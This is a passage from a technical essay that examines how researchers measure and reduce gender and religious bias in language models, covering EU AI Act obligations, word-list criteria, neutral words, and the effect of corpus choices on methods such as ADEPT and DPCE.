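Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems built by training models on data. Developers of these systems must examine their datasets for possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The article doesn't prescribe word lists, specify which religions to compare or set an acceptable score.

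These obligations do not yet apply. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for complying with the Act.

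The amendment also extends the legal basis under EU data protection law for some data processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may matter more for religion than for gender, because that law gives special protection to data about religious beliefs but not to data about gender.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed with the Act in mind, for finding and reducing bias in training text. The method counts how often a text mentions each group, removes strongly stereotyped sentences and swaps group words in others to even out the counts. It doesn't use prototypes, but every step depends on word lists, and the researchers criticise existing lists for being short, ambiguous or limited to Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

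They chose Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, which they describe as the five religions with the most members. They wanted to cover a large share of people while keeping the number of groups manageable. The description is wrong about Judaism, since there are roughly 15 million Jews in the world and more than 25 million Sikhs. There are still good reasons to include Judaism, such as the long history of discrimination against Jews.

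### Six criteria for a word

Görge and colleagues set out six requirements for every word on a list:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a word that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | It refers to a group or to a person in it | "Cow" as a female word |
| Correct | It has no spelling or other language errors | Any misspelled word |
| Unambiguous | It belongs to only one of the groups | "Monk" for Buddhism |
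| Free of association | It isn't a trait, job or stereotype linked to the group | "European" for Christianity |
| Simple | It isn't a group word joined to a neutral word | "Male developer" |
| Not a proper name | It isn't a personal name, even one typical of the group | "Markus" for Christianity |

They also recommend, but don't require, that a list include counterparts across groups and both singular and plural forms, and they recommend adding words until the measured bias stops changing.

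Few of the original triplets would meet these criteria if they were applied strictly. The words for synagogues, churches, mosques and scriptures don't refer to people. "Rabbi", "priest" and "imam" do, but they are also job titles, and "priest" isn't exclusive to Christianity. "Judaism", "Christianity" and "Islam" name religions, not their followers. That leaves "Jews", "Christians" and "Muslims" and the corresponding adjectives, though "Christian" is also a first name.

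The other words are still useful. A model might associate mosques with danger, and a list without "mosque" could miss that. But if the aim is to prevent unfair treatment of people, the words for people are more direct evidence. If they are mixed with words for buildings and books, the score can fall because of a change in how the model represents architecture. A separate result for each triplet would show where a change came from.

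The ban on associated words addresses a more serious problem. If "turban" helps define Muslims, the measure itself includes a stereotype. Debiasing would then have the strange goal of giving "turban" the same relation to the neutral words as the words listed for Christians.

### Generating and checking the words

Görge and colleagues generated candidate words with GPT-4.1. Their prompt contained the six criteria with good and bad examples. They ran it 15 times for each group, asking for 300 words each time, then combined the results and removed duplicates. They also prompted for missing plurals and counterparts. Then they removed any word that never appeared in a sample of web text.

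For gender, the researchers checked the most frequent candidates by hand. That didn't work for religion, because the most frequent candidates were often too general, such as "community" for Christianity, while useful words such as "protestant" ranked lower. Instead, they took the first 100 words the model produced for each religion, and one researcher checked these against the criteria. The final lists had 18 words for Buddhism, 53 for Christianity, 33 for Hinduism, 75 for Islam and 38 for Judaism.

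The check removed more than half of the candidates, so it was needed. But only one person did the checking, so we can't know how far another person would have agreed. For example, the checker removed "conservative", and deciding whether that word is a label for a branch of Judaism or an association takes judgement and some knowledge of the religion. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that linguists could improve the lists. Members of the religions could probably help too.

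For gender, the researchers could compare their results with an existing list of 222 pairs, 171 of which met their own criteria. GPT-4.1's raw output contained 80% of the female words and 84% of the male ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, produced only a little over half. After frequency ranking and human checking, the new gender list had 142 pairs and covered about 56% of the old one. The researchers found no comparable list for the five religions, so the completeness of their religion lists is untested.

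ADEPT couldn't use these lists without more work, because it needs matched words and the list for Islam has 57 more words than the list for Buddhism. Matching words across all five religions would give at most 18 sets, and probably far fewer, since many of the words for one religion have no equivalent in the others.

### Counting mentions of five religions

Görge and colleagues applied the lists to a sample of 50 million tokens of web text, news and Wikipedia. They measured imbalance with

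$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}-\frac1M\right|$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of mentions of group *i* and *M* is the number of groups. The score is zero when every group has the same share.

| Religion | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 16,725 | 60.9% |
| Islam | 5,416 | 19.7% |
| Judaism | 4,227 | 15.4% |
| Hinduism | 724 | 2.6% |
| Buddhism | 377 | 1.4% |

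Only Christianity has more than an equal share of 20%, so the score is its excess, 0.609 − 0.2, or 0.41. The maximum score is 1 − 1/*M*, or 0.8 for five religions. The paper gives it as 1/*M*, or 0.2, which its own result exceeds.

With only the three religions in Liang and colleagues' triplets, the same counts would give a score of 0.30 out of a possible 0.67. Leaving out Hindus and Buddhists therefore makes the text look more balanced, because those two groups appear in it least often.

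The low counts also make these groups hard to add to a prototype method. ADEPT uses the same number of sentences for every group, so with this text no religion could have more than 377. The 18 Buddhist words would have about 21 sentences each, fewer than ADEPT's minimum of 30 per word. A larger or more specialised collection of text could supply more sentences, but Buddhism might appear there in unusual contexts.

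An equal share of mentions for every religion is a debatable target. Görge and colleagues recognise that English texts mention Christianity often for historical reasons, and note that the score could use population shares instead. But a count of mentions doesn't distinguish respect from hostility, so texts could mention every religion equally often and still treat some worse than others.

### Why religious words are hard to swap

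To balance the text, Görge and colleagues replaced words for overrepresented groups with words for underrepresented ones. They tried a simple version, which picks a replacement at random from words of the same grammatical type, and a careful version. The careful one skips sentences with political or historical content, and uses a language model to choose most of the replacements and check the results. A human judge then looked at 100 sentences for each bias category:

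| Bias category | Correct decisions, simple version | Correct decisions, careful version | Imbalance: original, simple, careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 0.22, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 0.41, 0.22, 0.38 |

A correct decision could be to make a good swap or to leave the sentence alone. For religion, the simple version nearly halved the imbalance, but almost all of its decisions were wrong. The careful version barely changed the imbalance, and more than half of its decisions were wrong.

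The researchers' explanation is that writers mention gender incidentally but usually mention religion because it is relevant. "The engineer said she would review the code" still makes sense if "she" becomes "he". A sentence about a rabbi who reads the Torah in a synagogue stops making sense if only one of those words is replaced, and replacing all three changes what the sentence claims. This also supports Xie and Lukasiewicz, who found that training on swapped text worked less well for religion and race than for gender and suggested that the limits of swapping might be the reason.

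ADEPT doesn't swap words, so it avoids these false or ungrammatical sentences. But the same difference remains in its averages. If people mostly mention religion when it is the topic, the sentences about churches and mosques will differ in topic too, and the prototypes will mix that difference with any difference in how the model represents Christians and Muslims.

### Debiased data and biased models

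Görge and colleagues tested whether cleaner data produces a fairer model, but only for gender. They fine-tuned three models, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on the debiased text. They also fine-tuned the same models on ordinary text, a comparison that many earlier studies lack. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal: 50) | BBQ, gender (ideal: 0) | HellaSwag accuracy |
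|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.1 | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Original text | 60.3 | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Debiased, simple swaps | 63.1 | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Debiased, careful swaps | 62.5 | 0.077 | 54.6% |

BBQ is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and HellaSwag tests common-sense sentence completion. Both debiased versions scored better than the untouched model on the two bias tests, but fine-tuning on the original text improved both scores more, so the debiasing does not explain the lower measured bias. The results were inconsistent across all three models and the other benchmarks.

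The debiased text had a clear effect on a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". For stereotypically male jobs, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the original text favoured male words, with an imbalance of 0.30. Training on the carefully swapped text reduced this to 0.03. But for stereotypically female jobs, the imbalance towards female words grew from 0.10 to 0.24. The swaps only replaced male words with female ones, so the model produced more female words for all jobs, including those where it already produced too many.

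No such experiment exists for the religion lists. They are more carefully chosen than the triplets and cover more people, but it is unknown whether they help make a model fairer towards any religion.

### Which groups a real decision calls for

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues write that their definition of bias requires "carefully selecting the categories of the attribute based on real-world debiasing demands". They name résumé filtering, legal information extraction and general assistants as uses where fairness matters, but they don't connect their three religions to any of these uses. They used the triplets because an earlier paper had. For a system that screens job applicants in India, that choice would leave out the Hindu majority.

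Görge and colleagues come closer to meeting the condition with their five religions, because they start from a law that developers will have to follow. But their reason for picking these five doesn't come from that law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which they cite, prohibits discrimination on grounds of "religion or belief". It sets no minimum number of members and protects people without a religion, whom both lists omit. Worldwide membership is also a poor guide to who needs protection in a particular country, where a small minority may face more discrimination than a large one.

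No list can include every belief, so a developer has to start from the people the system will affect and the unfair treatment they are likely to face. That can change where the groups are divided as well as how many there are. In Northern Ireland, the main concern in employment law has long been discrimination between Catholics and Protestants. Both lists put them in the same group, and a bias in favour of one and against the other could cancel out in a single Christian prototype. A developer there would need a separate prototype for each. The words would again need care, since the obvious counterpart to a Catholic "priest" is a Protestant "minister", which usually means a politician in news text.

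## Neutral words: what is assumed to be unrelated to the group

After choosing the groups and the words for each one, researchers choose neutral words to compare the groups with. *ADEPT* describes these as nouns or adjectives that "should show no preference" for any group, such as "science" and "ambitious". Neutral words are part of the measure, so changing the list can change the score even if the model stays the same.

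### How the list changes the score

In the worked example with "engineer", "teacher" and "nurse", the divergence between male and female was 0.107 bits. Suppose we add nine more words at the same point as "teacher". None of them leans towards either gender. But each word's share is the height of the curve at that word divided by the sum of all the heights, and the new words raise that sum from 1.100 to 4.411. The shares of "engineer" and "nurse" fall to a quarter of what they were, and so does the divergence:

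| Neutral words | Male share of "engineer" | Male share of "nurse" | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.107 |
| 12 | 0.121 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 102 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

"Engineer" is equally lopsided in every row, with a male share 2.7 times its female share. If the list has only one neutral word, such as "nurse", the measured bias is zero for any model, because that word's share is 1 for every group.

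An extra word dilutes the score only if it is about as close to the prototypes as the rest of the list. A word at (0, 4), for example, has a curve height of only 0.0002, so adding it would change almost nothing.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias has the same weakness because it averages over the neutral words. In this example, the nine extra words would lower it from 0.30 to 0.07. DPCE's loss is a sum, so adding words can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

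Dilution also weakens debiasing in ADEPT's training. The weight *λ* is fixed, so padding the list with harmless words makes the bias term smaller.

A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing neutral words directly. For two neutral words *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, the difference in how far they lean towards male is

$$\ln\frac{p_{1|m}}{p_{1|f}}-\ln\frac{p_{2|m}}{p_{2|f}}=\frac{(m-f)\cdot(n_1-n_2)}{\rho^2}$$

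The other words on the list don't appear on the right-hand side. For "engineer" and "nurse", the difference is 2 in all three rows of the table.

### Where the lists come from

Yang and colleagues took ADEPT's neutral words from the DPCE paper and the 2017 version of the WEAT paper. Kaneko and Bollegala describe DPCE's words as ones they expect to be gender neutral, such as occupations. But they used the stereotyped words from their 2019 work on static embeddings, which treated stereotyped and gender-neutral words as separate categories.

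Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, print a selection from this list, limited to words that the model keeps as a single token. The words stereotyped as female include "nurse", "receptionist", "blonde", "gossip", "pink" and "softball". Those stereotyped as male include "engineer", "carpenter", "captain", "terrorist", "gangster" and "geek". It makes sense to train on such words because one would expect them to show bias, but a score computed from them probably overstates how far the model's vocabulary as a whole leans towards one gender.

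Some entries are strange. "Chairperson", which people adopted to avoid specifying gender, is on the female side. "Maid" is both a stereotyped word and one of the words that define "female". Tokpo and colleagues selected their words from DPCE's lists, so "maid" was presumably on both of those too. If so, DPCE's training pushes the vector for "maid" to be at right angles to itself, which is possible only if the vector shrinks to zero.

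### Training and testing on the same words

ADEPT's second source, the WEAT paper, causes a different problem because it also supplies the word lists for SEAT's three gender tests. Those lists, printed in Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), contain 41 different words for career, family, mathematics, science and the arts, such as "salary", "wedding", "algebra", "physics" and "poetry". The ADEPT paper doesn't say which of them it used, but its own example of a neutral word, "science", is on the list for the science test. If ADEPT used all 41, every neutral word in these tests was also used in training.

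The overlap probably extends to the gendered words in the mathematics and science tests, which are common words such as "she" and "brother". The career test uses first names instead, and the gender words that Tokpo and colleagues print include no first names. Gonen and Goldberg used names in all three tests because the methods they examined already handled the gendered words well.

A good SEAT score would therefore be weak evidence that ADEPT works on other words. But the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated ADEPT's results much. Its largest improvement was on the career test, where the names were probably not in the training lists. On the mathematics test, where both sides probably overlap with those lists, the association reversed and grew stronger. This result is more troubling if the model had trained on the same words.

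The overlap could also have given ADEPT an advantage over DPCE, whose own list came only from the 2019 work. The ADEPT paper doesn't say whether its rerun of DPCE used that list or ADEPT's.

Yang and colleagues found that ADEPT's stereotype score on StereoSet improved less than its SEAT and CrowS-Pairs scores. They suggest this is because ADEPT's training is more similar to SEAT and CrowS-Pairs, which score whole sentences. This explanation is odd because ADEPT's loss uses the vectors of single words. The words that ADEPT's training shares with SEAT are a simpler explanation for the SEAT result, though not for the CrowS-Pairs result.

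### What "neutral" means

Researchers use "neutral" in at least three senses. A word could be neutral because the groups are equally connected with it in fact, because a system ought to treat them as if they were, or because its definition doesn't mention either group. Many words are neutral in one sense and not in another:

| Word | Equal in fact? | Should be equal? | Unrelated by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
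| "nurse" (gender) | No, most nurses are women | Yes, when judging someone's work | Yes |
| "pregnant" (gender) | No | Depends on the use | No, or only barely |
| "terrorist" (religion) | Depends on the country, the period and who counts | Yes | Yes |

One sense of "neutral" is equal in fact, and the argument for it is accuracy. Most nurses are women, so a model that placed "nurse" equally close to men and women would be inaccurate. Researchers can check such facts against a census, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did when they predicted the share of women in 50 occupations. Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, objects to using "bias" both for models that reflect real differences between groups and for models that harm a group by getting those differences wrong. He proposes separate terms for the two. If he is right, zero is the wrong target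 for ADEPT's score on occupations, because an accurate model would score above zero.

However, text does not reliably reflect how common things are in the world. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* points out that people write about heads far more often than kidneys, and cites evidence that text exaggerates the real link between women and jobs held mostly by women. For a word like "ambitious", there may be no agreed statistic to compare the model with.

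Another difficulty with a word like "terrorist" is that a single distance can't represent both the share of terrorists who belong to a group and the share of the group who are terrorists, because the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. Suppose that 60 of the 100 terrorists in some country belong to a religious group with a million members. The group accounts for 60% of the terrorists, but only 0.006% of its members are terrorists. A model that puts the group's words near "terrorist" because of the first figure will make the second seem much higher than it is.

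**Equal by norm** is the sense that ADEPT's "should" suggests, and it fits the purpose of debiasing best. A hospital choosing between a male and a female nurse has no reason to care that most nurses are women. The statistics may also result partly from past discrimination, which a system that relied on them would help to continue. And people can decide that software shouldn't associate Muslims with terrorism without first settling the statistics on it.

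But a rule about how to treat people doesn't automatically apply to distances between vectors. An employer shouldn't hold pregnancy against an applicant, while a medical system needs to reflect that pregnancy mostly concerns women. Moving "pregnant" to an equal distance from men and women would damage the medical system, and it wouldn't stop an employer's screening system from penalising applications that contain the word.

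The easiest sense of "neutral" to apply consistently is **unrelated by definition**, because people who disagree about politics can usually agree that "nurse" doesn't mean a woman. This sense also explains why "pregnant" seems different from "nurse". Some cases are still hard. Some transgender men and non-binary people become pregnant, so whether "pregnant" is neutral depends on whether the groups are defined by sex or by gender identity. "Nurse" is also a verb that can mean "breastfeed".

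Words with neutral definitions aren't always used neutrally. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that people use words like "person" more like words for men than like words for women. Such words belong on a neutral list because a model's embeddings of them may not be neutral.

For a list meant for debiasing, the definition is a good first filter because it removes words like "pregnant" and "maid". The developer then has to decide which of the remaining words the system should treat equally, which depends on what the system does. The facts help the developer work out what accurate information the model might lose.

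### Bias in how neutral words group together

Neutral words may still cluster by stereotype even if each one is equally close to male and female words. Gonen and Goldberg tested this on two sets of debiased static embeddings, one produced by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and the other from the 2018 embeddings paper that is the likely source of ADEPT's gender pairs. In both sets, "nurse" should no longer be closer to explicitly female words, but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

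Gonen and Goldberg removed the words that each debiasing method had defined as gendered, then took the remaining words that had leaned most strongly towards male or female before debiasing. They sorted 1,000 of these into two clusters using only the vectors. Then they trained a classifier on 1,000 such words and tested whether it could predict the original lean of 4,000 others. They also checked whether professions that had leaned male still had more male-leaning words among their nearest neighbours.

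| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before, after | 2018 method: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Correct guesses on new words | 98.3%, 88.9% | 98.7%, 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.75, 0.61 | 0.82, 0.79 |

Random guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information about which words had leaned male or female remained. Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing changes how a word relates to "he" and "she" but leaves most of its similarities to other words unchanged.

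ADEPT's score can also be zero when neutral words are still separated by gender stereotype. For example, the male prototype could be at (1, 0, 0) and the female one at (−1, 0, 0), with "engineer" and "mechanic" near (0, 1, 3), "nurse" and "receptionist" near (0, 1, −3), and the first coordinate of all four words exactly 0. Each word is then equally far from both prototypes, so the score is zero, but the third coordinate perfectly separates the stereotypically male jobs from the stereotypically female ones. ADEPT's representation term would tend to preserve this separation.

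Some of the clustering may be harmless. The words that leaned most strongly male included "rookie" and "training camp", and those that leaned most strongly female included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Any good embedding would separate sports terms from words for underwear, whatever it had learned about gender, and most people wouldn't call "breastfeeding" a neutral word. The figures therefore probably overstate how much *unwanted* gender information remains. However, a classifier could still use the remaining information as a stand-in for gender, whatever its origin, and this is Gonen and Goldberg's main concern.

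Tokpo and colleagues ran a similar test on contextual embeddings from BERT-large and ALBERT-large. They trained a simple classifier to tell female words from male ones, then applied it to stereotyped words in sentences without gendered words. They compared the results before and after debiasing with three methods, including DPCE. After debiasing with Liang and colleagues' method, the classifier still identified the stereotyped gender in ALBERT-large almost as accurately as before, though with less confidence.

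Tokpo and colleagues also found that DPCE drastically reduced bias in BERT-large on one standard measure, SEAT, but increased it on another, which uses word probabilities. Yang and colleagues had applied DPCE to the same model and found that all three SEAT effects grew. The SEAT results may differ because Tokpo and colleagues used a version that compares the vectors of words instead of whole sentences.

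### Control words and longer lists

A small distance between "muslim" and "dirty" may mean little unless "muslim" is farther from ordinary words. In *A Bayesian approach*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add two control lists to the usual stereotyped words. One contains ordinary words such as "hamburger", "velociraptor" and "attic". The other contains words about people that don't express a stereotype, because any word about people might be closer to "muslim" than "hamburger" is.

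They then fit a statistical model that estimates each group word's average distance to four sets of words: stereotypes of its own group, stereotypes of other groups, the human control words and the ordinary ones. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each average. They applied it to three static embeddings trained on news, Reddit posts and other web text.

With the short word lists that researchers commonly use, there was usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias. Religion words were not systematically closer to the stereotypes of their own group than to those of other groups in any of the three embeddings. The nearest words to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes of Muslims, but the nearest words to "priest" were human control words. In the Reddit embedding, gender words were much closer to the stereotyped words (a distance of about 0.6) than to the controls (about 0.9). However,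 male and female stereotypes were about equally close, so this wasn't clear evidence of a difference between the genders.

The religion test has only 11 stereotyped words, and only three of them ("judgemental", "conservative" and "familial") describe stereotypes about Christians. With so few words, the test's estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate bias.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also simulate word lists with no bias and report that about 38% give a WEAT effect size at least as extreme as the 1.27 in their example. The 38% figure looks like a mistake. In the simulation they describe, each of 16 words gets an independent random score, and a gap of 1.27 standard deviations between two groups of eight should occur in about 1% of cases. Their statistical model doesn't depend on the 38% figure.

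Their control list also shows how hard it is to find neutral words. It includes "eid", a Muslim festival, and "epistles" and "parable", which are strongly associated with the Bible. A few such words have little effect in a long list but would matter in a list of ten.

Rozado tested the effect of list length more directly. He measured whether positive or negative words are more associated with one group in seven static embeddings, using WEAT's list of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, a dictionary of 3,623 positive and negative words, and 15 other lists. The results mostly agreed, but he found no difference between men and women with WEAT's list, while with the others he often found that women were associated with positive words. The results from WEAT's list also suggested a bias against religious faith, while most of the others showed a mild bias against the *lack* of faith.

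The choice of occupations can be just as misleading. Rozado points out that "programmer" and "engineer" are closer to men in most embeddings, but so are "janitor", "plumber", "beggar" and "murderer". A researcher who included only prestigious jobs would conclude that the embeddings favour men. That might still be true of prestigious jobs, which could be what matters for a particular system.

Despite its length, the 3,623-word dictionary missed a slight negative association with common words for African Americans that many of the other lists detected. Rozado also notes that such dictionaries often label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although one describes a victim and the other a character flaw. Positive associations aren't always fair either, since calling women "delicate" may be both a compliment and a stereotype.

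Gonen and Goldberg, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, and Rozado all studied static embeddings, so their numbers don't apply to BERT or later models. Short and selective word lists probably cause the same problems in those models, because the problems come from having too few words or the wrong ones.

### Words left out of training

No list can include every word a system might encounter, so a debiased model has to treat unlisted words fairly too. ADEPT's formula suggests which of these will benefit. The score is zero when (*m* − *f*)·*n*<sub>j</sub> is the same for every listed word. If an unlisted word's vector is a weighted average of listed words' vectors, its product with *m* − *f* is also the same, because it is a weighted average of identical numbers.

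Suppose that after training the male and female prototypes are at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), while "engineer", "teacher" and "nurse" are at their old positions with a third coordinate of 0. Each word is equally far from both prototypes, so the score is zero. The same is true of the distances for "lecturer", which is halfway between "engineer" and "teacher". But "plumber", at (0.5, 1, 1), is closer to the male prototype, and measuring the words in the training list would not reveal this.

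This is a reason to choose varied words. A word unlike the others extends the protection in a new direction, while nine near-synonyms of "teacher" would protect few new words and dilute the score. Tokpo and colleagues also warn that DPCE may not work for words outside its lists.

In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a debiasing method on synonyms. They trained small networks to edit a language model's weights so that the model would give a stereotyped sentence and its opposite the same probability, using StereoSet items such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys". They kept the test words separate from the training words. But the networks compute each edit from the test sentences, so the main results don't show how an edit affects words it didn't involve.

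For a harder test, Xu and colleagues replaced words like "soft" with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. These are the stereotype scores for gender, where 50 is ideal:

| Model | Original words, before editing | Synonyms, before editing | Synonyms, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 | 45.4 | 49.2 |

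Xu and colleagues conclude that their method usually removes bias from related words. That conclusion is fair for race, where all four models moved closer to 50, and for religion, where three did. For gender, only Llama clearly improved, and Mistral got much worse. After editing, Llama's three scores on synonyms are within 0.01 of its scores on the original words, which suggests a copying error.

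More surprisingly, the middle column shows that replacing the words with synonyms removed most of the measured gender bias before any editing. Either the models' stereotypes are tied to particular words, or many of the synonyms don't fit the sentences. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and "soft" can describe a voice or a pillow as well as a person. Either way, little gender bias was left, so the test can't show whether the editing would have removed it.

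Debiasing can also damage unlisted words. When Yang and colleagues reran DPCE, its overall language modelling score on StereoSet fell sharply, possibly because DPCE's second term protects only sentences with gendered words. *The Elephant in the Room* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that neutral words are essential for preserving a model's ability to represent meaning. It reduces the damage by adding a loss term to DPCE for the meaning of neutral words.

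Another option is to avoid handmade lists. Dai, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Extrinsic Social Bias in Pre-trained Language Models via Continuous Prompts Adjustment*, argue that such lists are too short and narrow, and use the model's entire vocabulary instead. They report better results on three language tasks than all the methods they compared theirs with. However, their method replaces the lists of group words, and it needs training examples labelled by group, which a developer may not have.

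A simpler check for ADEPT and DPCE would be to split the neutral words at random before training, debias the model with one half and measure the bias on the other. Neither paper reports such a test.

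## The sentences behind a prototype: how the corpus changes the result

After settling the word lists, researchers still have to choose the sentences from which the model computes the words' vectors. These sentences determine how often each word appears, and therefore how much it counts in the average. They also supply the context that shapes each vector.

### A prototype as a weighted average

ADEPT averages all the vectors for a group's words at once, so a word with more sentences has more influence. If word *w* appears in *n*<sub>w</sub> of the group's *N* sentences and has an average vector of *μ*<sub>w</sub>, the prototype is

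$$e^{a}=\sum_{w}\frac{n_w}{N}\,\mu_w$$

These weights can make two group prototypes differ in a way that the paired words do not. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector is gender and the second is royalty. "King" is at (1, 1), "queen" at (−1, 1), "man" at (1, 0) and "woman" at (−1, 0), so the words in each pair differ only in gender. If "king" makes up 10% of the male sentences and "queen" 40% of the female ones, with "man" and "woman" making up the rest, the male prototype is at (1, 0.1) and the female one at (−1, 0.4). The female prototype has the higher royalty value, even though "king" and "queen" have the same one.

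ADEPT would count this as gender bias. Suppose the neutral words are "palace" at (0, 1) and "factory" at (0, −1), with *ρ* = 1. Neither word leans towards a gender, but "palace" gets 69% of the female prototype's closeness and only 55% of the male prototype's, which gives a bias score of 0.015 bits. Training would then change the model to correct a quirk of the corpus.

A general formula separates the two sources of difference. For each pair *k*, let *a*<sub>k</sub> be the male word's share of the male sentences and *b*<sub>k</sub> the female word's share of the female ones. Let *m*<sub>k</sub> and *f*<sub>k</sub> be the two words' average vectors and *s*<sub>k</sub> the midpoint between them. The difference between the prototypes is then

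$$m-f=\sum_k\frac{a_k+b_k}{2}\,(m_k-f_k)+\sum_k(a_k-b_k)\,s_k$$

The sum containing *m*<sub>k</sub> − *f*<sub>k</sub> adds up the differences within pairs, which the researcher wants to measure. The sum containing *s*<sub>k</sub> comes entirely from unequal shares. In the example, this second sum is (0.1 − 0.4) × (0, 1) = (0, −0.3), which is the whole royalty gap.

If both words in every pair have the same number of sentences, *a*<sub>k</sub> equals *b*<sub>k</sub> and the unwanted sum disappears. ADEPT discards sentences to make the counts equal. With 1,000 sentences for each gender, the example starts with 100 for "king" and 900 for "man", and 400 for "queen" and 600 for "woman". Cutting each pair to its smaller count leaves 100 each for "king" and "queen" and 600 each for "man" and "woman". Both prototypes then have a royalty of 1/7, and the score is zero.

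One pair can still dominate the others when counts are equal within each pair. In most text, "he" and "she" are far more common than "uncle" and "aunt", so a balanced prototype may still reflect little besides pronouns. A researcher could avoid both problems by averaging each word's vectors and then averaging the results, which gives every word the same weight. This method also keeps all the sentences, but a rare word with a poorly estimated average counts as much as a common one.

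### ADEPT's corpus tests

Yang and colleagues tested three changes to the sentences. They removed words with fewer than 30 sentences, equalised the counts within pairs, and limited the number of sentences to 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For each version, they retrained BERT's own weights for 500 steps and ran two benchmarks:

| Sentences | StereoSet: language modelling score | StereoSet: stereotype score | StereoSet: combined score (ICAT) | CrowS-Pairs |
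|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.67 | 62.34 | 65.28 | 52.29 |
| At least 30 per word | 85.98 | 61.85 | 65.61 | 53.05 |
| Equal counts within pairs | 86.73 | 62.33 | 65.34 | 53.44 |
| Limit of 100 | 86.49 | 60.86 | 67.71 | 53.82 |
| Limit of 1,000 | 86.17 | 61.17 | 66.92 | 51.91 |
| Limit of 10,000 | 86.75 | 61.55 | 66.71 | 52.29 |
| Ideal | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The researchers conclude that the minimum of 30 and the equal counts "help improve the performance". Equal counts improved the stereotype score by only 0.01 points and worsened the CrowS-Pairs score. The minimum of 30 improved the stereotype score by half a point but worsened the CrowS-Pairs score and lowered the language modelling score. ICAT improved by only 0.06 with equal counts and 0.32 with the minimum.

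The smallest corpus had the best stereotype score and ICAT, but Yang and colleagues chose the limit of 10,000 for their main experiments and didn't explain why. They describe the limit as applying to a group's whole set of sentences, but the main gender experiment had 44,683 sentences per gender, so the limit probably applies to each word.

None of these differences is large enough to support a conclusion. The CrowS-Pairs scores in the table correspond to between 136 and 141 stereotypical choices out of 262 gender pairs. Even if the models with the highest and lowest scores disagreed on only five pairs, all five would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. The paper reports only one run per setting, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

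The result for the minimum of 30 suggests that they would vary. In a set of 44,683 sentences, a word with fewer than 30 sentences has less than 0.07% of the weight, so removing a few dozen such words should barely move the prototype. Yet removing them changed the stereotype score more than using equal counts did, even though equal counts can move the prototype a long way. Random variation in training is a likely explanation.

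The tests were also unlikely to show the benefit of a large corpus, because 500 steps of 32 sentences cover only 16,000 sentences, while the main gender experiment had about 110,000, including those for neutral words.

A more direct test would be to split the sentences in half at random, compute each prototype from both halves and compare the results. For *n* independent sentences, the expected squared distance between the sample average and the true average is *V*/*n*, where *V* is the expected squared distance between a single vector and the true average. The typical error is therefore about 18% of √*V* with 30 sentences, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Sentences from the same article aren't independent, so the real errors would be somewhat larger. Even so, a prototype built from tens of thousands of sentences should have little random error. Unequal word counts and unrepresentative contexts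 are bigger problems, and adding more sentences of the same kind won't fix either.

### Where the averaging method came from

ADEPT and DPCE both average contextual vectors, an idea that comes from *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020). The paper turns contextual models into static embeddings so that researchers can study them with the older and better developed tools for static embeddings. It applies the method to nine sets of weights from five kinds of model: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT.

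The method takes sentences from English Wikipedia that contain a given word, combines the vectors of the word's tokens in each sentence, and then combines the results across sentences. Bommasani and colleagues compared averages with minimums and maximums at both steps and found that averages worked best. They also tried giving the model the word by itself, which worked much worse.

The vectors were judged by how well their similarities matched human judgements for 4,917 word pairs. The table gives the correlations for the standard small BERT on four datasets, using the best layer for each. The sentences were divided among the 2,005 words in the datasets, with common words getting more.

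| Sentences in total | Average per word | RG65 | WS353 | SIMLEX999 | SIMVERB3500 (verbs) |
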